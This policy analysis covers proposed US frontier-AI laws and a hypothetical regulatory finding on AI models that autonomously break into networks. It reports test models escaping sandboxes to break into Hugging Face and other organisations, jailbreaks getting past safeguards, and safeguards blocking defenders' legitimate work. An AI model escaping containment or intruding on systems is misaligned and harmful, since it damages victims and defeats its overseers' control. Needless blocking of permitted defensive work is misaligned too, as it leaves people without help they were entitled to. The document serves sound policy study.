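Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, the same month as the export letter. The law it proposes would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models for four dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others) and publish the results. They would also have to start working regularly with an outside evaluator within six months of the law's passage.

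Anthropic offers several options for blocking unsafe models. In one of them, the agency could act only after identifying one of four violations:

- The company has not completed or published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards.

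The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models, or in extreme cases limits on models already in use. To prevent overreach, Anthropic suggests a rule that the agency "may not pursue remedies based on its own assessment of risk". The agency might also have to ask a court for any remedy, with temporary measures available for imminent dangers.

Justice Stevens used the phrase "significant risk" in the benzene case, but there a government agency had to make the finding and defend its evidence. Here the company or its evaluator would make the finding, and the agency would need to prove only that the report reached that conclusion, which is easy. Disputes would instead arise earlier, when the company chooses its evaluator and shows it the model. A company is unlikely to publish a conclusion that its own product is too dangerous to sell and then keep selling it, so the fourth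 violation would depend almost entirely on the outside evaluator.

The Pentagon dispute supports this design. If officials could act only on an outsider's published finding, it would have been much harder for Emil Michael to both negotiate the contract and write the risk assessment. Anthropic also proposes that the agency hold all models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards, which would have helped the company in June.

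The June episode also shows the plan's main weakness. Governments know more than private testers about some threats, but the agency could not act directly on that knowledge. Suppose a trusted partner shows officials a way around a model's safeguards, and the last outside evaluation found no significant risk. The agency would have to persuade an evaluator to look again or claim that the earlier evaluation had been inadequate. It would also be unable to act directly if intelligence agencies learned that a hostile group was using the model, and the evaluator might not be allowed to see the evidence.

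An agency that disagrees with an evaluator could also get around the limit by deciding that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time, since both are listed violations. Officials would then be acting on their own view of the risk while giving a procedural reason, which a judge would find harder to check than an open disagreement about danger.

Giving legal force to a private body's conclusion can raise a constitutional problem. In the 2025 case about phone subsidies, the challengers also argued that the Federal Communications Commission had handed power to the private company that administers the fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the Commission kept the final decision. Anthropic's plan should survive the same test if the agency chooses whether to act and a court approves the remedy.

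In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was lobbying for bill text based on the framework. Under that text, the government could block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. The harm would not have to occur first. An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would examine the company periodically. The company could pay the evaluator as long as the payment did not affect its independence, which is hard to enforce when the evaluator wants to be hired again. The June framework has better protections, including random assignment of highly rated evaluators and pooled funding.

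### Giving the decision to the government

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, organized a letter to Senate leaders in September that rejects the idea behind Anthropic's plan. Its signatories, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, want the government to set binding safety standards because, they say, companies cannot "be trusted with setting the rules". They also want mandatory independent evaluations.

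Senate negotiators, including majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were then discussing something between the two positions. They were working on a duty for developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Under the proposal, the government could also block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. The Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would put much of the burden of proof on the companies, at least for the design duty.

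The senators disagreed about who should run the tests and had published no bill text. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether a bill would appear before the election.

Two newer bills differ on who would test AI models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before release but rely on private verifiers. The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before public release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous, Hashim and colleagues report. In a statement, Jacobs's office also promises "targeted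 emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

Government testing removes the conflict of interest, but it makes the law depend on whether the agency has enough capable staff to keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, made this point about a different framework, in which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests every model but a developer may release its model if the tests run late. The institute also noted that with about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of evaluators from nothing. That seems right for now, but a regulator that must clear many more products than it can handle builds up a backlog, as the EPA has with 571 notices for new chemicals waiting.

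Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, but its emergency power would begin almost immediately. During those 18 months, the Secretary would have to judge emergencies without the standards and routine tests that the rest of the law is meant to provide.

### A ban that needs no finding

Some campaigners want Congress to judge the danger itself. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely.

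If Congress passed such a ban, no agency would have to prove that superintelligence is dangerous. When courts review ordinary economic laws, they require only a rational reason from Congress, not the record of evidence they expect from an agency. A later administration could enforce the ban weakly, but it could not repeal it by issuing a new rule, the way the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas finding.

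Someone would still have to decide which projects the ban covers, and developers can't test whether a system outperforms people until they have built it. The law would need a substitute that officials could check beforehand, such as computing power or the degree of automation in the research. Lifting the ban would also require a judgment about whether scientists agree, so the finding would come at the end instead of the beginning, and the burden of proof would fall on those who want to build. Marijuana's 56 years in Schedule I suggest that the law should specify who makes that finding and how.

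The SAFE AI Act contains a milder version, under which an agency, CAISI, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. It is more flexible than a statutory ban, but easier for the next administration to loosen.

### Whether federal law should replace state law

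The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The July text of the FRONTIER Act was narrower but had no end date. Under that text, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. The Senate plan would also have overridden state laws.

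American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out supporters' argument that one national standard is better for innovation than a patchwork of state laws. Preemption drew opposition from both parties. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake", and that the conservative Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter". Anthropic's framework would allow preemption only if the federal law matched or exceeded the strongest measures the framework proposes, and would still leave companies open to lawsuits under other state laws.

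The patchwork argument is fairly weak for these three laws, because they closely resemble each other and the federal drafts borrowed from them. The argument against preemption is stronger when the federal law depends on a finding. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, states would lose their authority over frontier safety whether or not the Secretary found a model dangerous. The reporting duties would still apply, but a Secretary who disliked regulation could leave the emergency power unused. State laws like California's don't require an official finding, so they would keep working through a change of government in Washington.

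None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues considered serious in December would preempt stronger state laws. Maloy, the only Republican among the bills' sponsors, praised the SAFE AI Act for leaving Utah room to set its own safeguards. Dropping preemption may still lose votes, since a national standard was much of the bills' appeal to Republicans who want lighter regulation, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version of his own bill.

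## A worked example: a finding on AI systems that can break into computer networks

No American agency can yet make a threshold finding about AI, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose Congress has passed a one-sentence law requiring an Administrator to restrict any frontier model that, in his judgment, may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public safety. He starts with models that can break into computer networks without human help. The evidence for this danger is probably stronger than for any other feared from AI, because testers can measure the ability without hurting anyone and because AI systems broke into several real organizations in 2026.

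### Which models to cover

Training compute would be a poor way for the Administrator to define this class. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are OpenAI models from the same year, and a compute threshold would probably cover both or neither. But on the hardest test network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Sol failed every time and Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

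He can't define the class by purpose either, because a rule about models designed for hacking would miss most of the capable ones. AISI thinks skill at attacking networks increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

A definition based on tested ability is better, and a developer has already written one. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can build working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The company gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at its launch in mid-November. The definition is too loose for a law because companies would argue over "many" and "hardened". The Administrator could replace those words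 with a pass mark on a reference network.

A strict pass mark leaves out models that have already broken into real systems, because many real networks are weaker than the test network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's hard network but took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. Claude Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model, got into a real company's systems with basic techniques. An easier test network would cover more of these models, but it would soon cover nearly every leading model.

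The third option is to cover any model that has entered someone's systems without permission. That would include Sol and Opus 4.7, but only after a break-in had happened and been noticed. The draft therefore uses tested ability to decide which models are covered, and cites past break-ins as evidence.

The finding also has to cover internal models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the main driver of the July attack was an OpenAI research prototype that the company never meant to release. A finding about released models would have missed it. One drawback of covering internal models is that a company would have to test each one before putting it to work, when the company knows least about what the model can do.

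The finding might then read:

1. The class is general-purpose AI models, released or internal, that can take administrative control of a well-secured reference network without human help, in most of at least ten runs, with their safeguards switched off.
2. The harm is unauthorized entry into computer networks that causes at least $1 billion in damage or cuts off an essential service such as electricity or hospital care.
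3. Models in this class contribute to a danger of that harm that may reasonably be anticipated, because people may misuse them or because the models may break in while pursuing some other task.

Training compute is still used, but only to determine whose models must take the test. The third sentence uses the Clean Air Act's word "contribute" so that a company can't escape regulation by pointing to a rival's equally capable model.

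### The test results

AISI published its results on 1 December 2026. Its test network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research and took five months to build. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weak path for the model to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median successful run cost $168 in model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

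If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 attempts give 95 percent confidence that the model's true success rate on this network is at least 78 percent. Progress has been fast. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish a smaller, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

A challenger would begin with the limits that AISI itself listed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarizes them. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. It was small, had no real users, and did not use the cloud services that most organizations rely on. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons.

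The setup error should worry the Administrator most, because he could have fixed it. Twelve more runs at the median price would cost about $2,000 in model usage, and a court would reasonably ask why he relied on a flawed test when repeating it was cheap. Adding human defenders would cost far more, and he could defend leaving them out if he explained what the result does and doesn't show. In other ways, the test may have understated the models' abilities. AISI noted that better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper could all have improved their results.

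A second tester's results make the finding less dependent on one network. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges in an evaluation on real software and hardware, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The results help both sides, since the improvement between generations is large but neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

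*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), published by Britain's science ministry (DSIT) and cyber agency (NCSC), also cautions that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a system can find and fix real flaws. Lawyers for a company challenging the finding would cite this warning prominently.

### The break-ins of summer 2026, and who knew about them

The July attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI gave its models very hard security problems in a closed test environment. After escaping, the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn its models were responsible until about a week after the attack.

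After OpenAI admitted this, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet and entered real organizations' systems, affecting a total of three organizations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the test instructions wrongly told the models they had no internet access, and the models mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a fourth incident, in AISI's testing, which involved a Claude model that testers had deliberately connected to the internet.

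Companies would describe all of these as failures by testers. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. That is a fair answer to a finding about released products, but it is weak if the finding covers internal models, because Hugging Face suffered the same damage whatever the reason.

Over four days in early July, suspected Chinese hackers ran a system built from publicly available AI agents against government networks in Taiwan, according to Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*. They compromised 85 accounts, copied more than 2,500 personnel records and got into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*. This is the best evidence of deliberate misuse, though it comes from Dream, a security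 company with products to sell. No published account estimates losses near $1 billion from any of the summer's incidents.

Nearly all of what the public knows about the incidents in testing came from the developers. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in late May, and on 27 June a monitoring alert led them to the models' unauthorized activity, but they let the test continue. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, later reviewed what happened, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the missed warnings fell outside their main task. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days on the company's premises, and they report that, apart from what they flagged, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. This was more access than any company was required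 to give, but the company under investigation still chose the period and controlled the records.

Public databases can't fill the gap. One entry, the OECD's *Chinese Hackers Use AI to Automate and Conceal Cyberattacks* (2026), is an AI-written summary that combines a Google report on Chinese hackers with an unrelated case of false news about natural disasters in a Chinese county. A judge applying the substantial-evidence test would give it no weight. Since the victims in Anthropic's case hadn't noticed the attacks, any count of reported incidents is probably too low, by an unknown amount.

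A reporting duty would help if it covered testing. Ted Lieu's Homeland Security bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, requires reports only of certain events that happen outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. It might therefore not have required a report of the Hugging Face attack, which its sponsors named as an example when they introduced it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what engineers asked for and what the models then did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Publication could expose victims and teach attackers, so a duty to keep the records and hand them to the agency seems more sensible. The statute could also create a presumption against a company that has lost its records, as EU judges did with Zalando's user numbers.

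### What the models add

Skilled people broke into networks long before AI, so the Administrator must show that these models make things worse. AISI showed only that the new models can do alone, for a few hundred dollars, what an OpenAI model from a few months earlier couldn't. It did not measure how much they help a human attacker.

A direct test would take people of similar skill, give half of them the model and ask everyone to break into the same defended network. The difference in how often each half got in would measure the model's contribution. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a network with human defenders, and without one, a finding lacks direct evidence on its central question, which is how much the model helps attackers.

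The next question is what attackers could use instead. RUSI, a British defence research institute, expects the ability to spread across many models, and notes that a Chinese security company has reported progress with its own system. That spread would help a company argue that regulation is futile, as the EPA argued against its own vehicle standards. But the hackers in Taiwan already had public tools, and a model that cuts a four-day operation to one day would still add to the danger.

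The companies' best evidence is the safeguards on released models. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one forbidden answer about 59 percent of the time. The real chance of a successful attack could be much lower, since OpenAI watches suspicious accounts and one forbidden answer is not a completed attack.

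### A calculation with assumed inputs

Suppose that 10 models fall into the class, that each has a 1-in-100 chance per year of contributing to a billion-dollar incident, and that the chances are independent. Nobody has measured the 1-in-100 figure. The chance that all 10 models get through a year without an incident is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, which leaves a 9.6 percent chance of at least one incident. Over five years there are 50 model-years, and the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 percent.

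| Assumed yearly chance per model | At least one incident in 1 year | In 2 years | In 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 1 in 200 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 22.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% |

The middle row assumes that half of the incidents in the top row would have happened anyway with other tools. The top row also assumes that the ten models' safeguards fail independently. If one newly discovered trick defeated every company's safeguards at once, the ten models would succeed or fail together, and the yearly chance in the top row would be close to 1 percent, but the disaster would be larger.

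The 1 in 100 could be the product of three further guesses: a 1-in-2 chance that a serious attacker gets past a model's safeguards in a given year, a 1-in-5 chance that he picks a target worth a billion dollars, and a 1-in-10 chance that he succeeds despite the defenders. AISI's results bear only on the last guess, and only loosely, because its network had no human defenders. The calculation depends mostly on numbers with no data behind them, so the Administrator should publish it as an illustration and not base the finding on it.

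### The draft under four legal tests

The draft finding is strongest under the Clean Air Act's test, "may reasonably be anticipated". The Administrator can combine the network tests, the summer's break-ins and official forecasts, much as the EPA combined inconclusive studies of lead. The cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand used similar language in *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They anticipated that frontier models would transform attack and defence, and added: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI tools will enable more states and private groups to break into networks. A challenger would dispute the inference from a small, unwatched test network to a billion-dollar loss, and would argue that "public safety" in the law doesn't cover financial damage. A court applying the lenient arbitrary-and-capricious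 test would probably uphold the finding if the Administrator had answered the known criticisms of the tests, but it would not defer to him on the meaning of "public safety".

The draft would have trouble meeting the "significant risk" test from the benzene case. Courts came to expect an estimate of the risk, and the Administrator's estimate changes tenfold depending on one unmeasured input. Justice Stevens's one-in-a-thousand example was also about a particular person's odds of dying, and a society-wide disaster can look trivial when averaged over the population. Even if a cyberattack killed 50 Americans every year, the average American's yearly risk would be about one in seven million. A statute that uses this test would have to say that it means the risk to the country as a whole.

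The "unreasonable risk" test requires weighing a model's benefits against its risks. On the top row's assumptions, the expected loss is 10 × 0.01 × $1 billion, or $100 million a year, and the benefits of popular general-purpose models would easily outweigh that. The answer changes if some incidents are far worse. If one in a hundred cost $1 trillion and the rest $1 billion, the average incident would cost about $11 billion and the expected loss would be $1.1 billion a year. Nearly all of that loss would come from disasters that nobody has seen, so the Administrator would be arguing about the rarest cases, where he has the least evidence.

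Companies could also show that restrictions do harm. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that when Hugging Face tried to fight off the July attack with Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards blocked much of the work, and the defenders turned to an open Chinese model. Similarly, the judges who threw out the first asbestos ban faulted the EPA for ignoring the dangers of substitutes. Such harm is a reason to choose a remedy that keeps hacking skills available to verified defenders, but a weaker reason to have no finding at all.

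The draft would most likely fail to establish an "imminent hazard". The test in the phenformin case was whether serious harm was substantially likely before the ordinary procedure could end. If that procedure takes two years, the table gives a likelihood of 18.2 percent on the higher assumption and 2 percent on the lower one. A judge might be persuaded by the higher figure but surely not by the lower. A challenger would add that, when AISI's results came out, the NCSC told organizations to reassess their defences, whereas a government that believed disaster was imminent would have been expected to do more. An emergency order would need evidence about one model, such as a working way around its safeguards that the company had failed to fix.

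### Months between models, years between rules

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, was still holding back GPT-6 Astra in late August and launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The EPA took 32 months to make its greenhouse gas finding after the Supreme Court told it to decide, and OSHA has taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard.

AISI estimates the longest security task, measured by how long human experts need, that a model can complete alone with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over 32 months, the slower rate would multiply the length by 16 and the faster one by about 110. Over the 94 days of the phenformin suspension, the faster rate would multiply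 it by 1.6. The factor of 110 is not a reliable forecast, because trends like this can speed up or slow down. But a record that is 32 months old would describe models with very different abilities from the ones on sale.

Defining the class by ability lets the finding apply to new models, but the reference network becomes outdated. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected Zero Energy to last a lot longer. It took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI tried them. Within a year or so most leading models may pass, and the class would then do little to identify the unusually dangerous ones.

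Testing is fast. AISI examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published within three weeks. Building the network, answering comments and going to court take longer. The Administrator could complete these steps once, for the class and the rules for updating the test, and then add each new model in a short decision based on its results. A company could challenge the decision about its own model without reopening the whole finding. Courts might resist if each new reference network changed the class substantially, since companies would have had no chance to comment on the change.

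### Whether to wait for more evidence

Under the draft, officials would act before anyone has suffered the harm it describes, and people who study AI policy disagree about whether they should. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that policy needs evidence but argue that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point to tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for more evidence delayed regulation and protected those industries. They propose making evidence-gathering the first aim of regulation, set out 15 goals for doing so, and find that seven jurisdictions, including the United States, the EU and China, have substantial room to do more.

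The historical comparison is only partly fair. By 1965 many smokers had died, and researchers could count them. There are no billion-dollar AI cyberattacks to count yet, so a request for better evidence may be sincere. The comparison works better for information that companies already have. OpenAI's staff had seen warnings weeks before the July attack, and the public learned of them in late August. In their September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

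The opposite default has a long history too. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. This rule has an advantage, because early fears about a technology often turn out wrong, and nobody can count the useful products that a mistaken restriction prevented. The trouble Hugging Face had with Anthropic's safeguards is a small example of the harm caution can do. But the rule assumes that harm shows up in time for somebody to respond. It also assumes that whoever has to make the case can get the facts, which turned out to be false in the summer of 2026.

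Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors took a position between the two in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. They want evidence to guide policy and policy to help produce evidence, for example by encouraging companies to evaluate models before release and protecting outsiders who test them. Casper and colleagues propose something similar. The main difference is what a government should do while that evidence is being gathered. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which 30 countries backed and Yoshua Bengio chaired, called this the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on early evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared.

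In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that regulators first require companies to follow broad safety principles, because regulators have limited expertise and information. They would supervise companies closely and quickly build up their own staff, then write detailed rules as knowledge improves. A broad principle is hard to enforce against a company that disagrees about what it means, so this approach depends heavily on the quality of the supervision.

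Hacking is one of the better cases for waiting, because small break-ins will probably come before a very large one, and regulators can learn from each. Waiting is much riskier for a model that could help someone release a pathogen, because the first clear proof might be an epidemic. Even for hacking, an experiment comparing attackers with and without the model would narrow much of the dispute. Thierer's test requires a compelling case, and a large difference between the two groups would do much to establish one. Running the experiment properly requires a model with its safeguards off, which only the developer can supply, so a law that makes regulation depend on the result should also require companies to provide the model.
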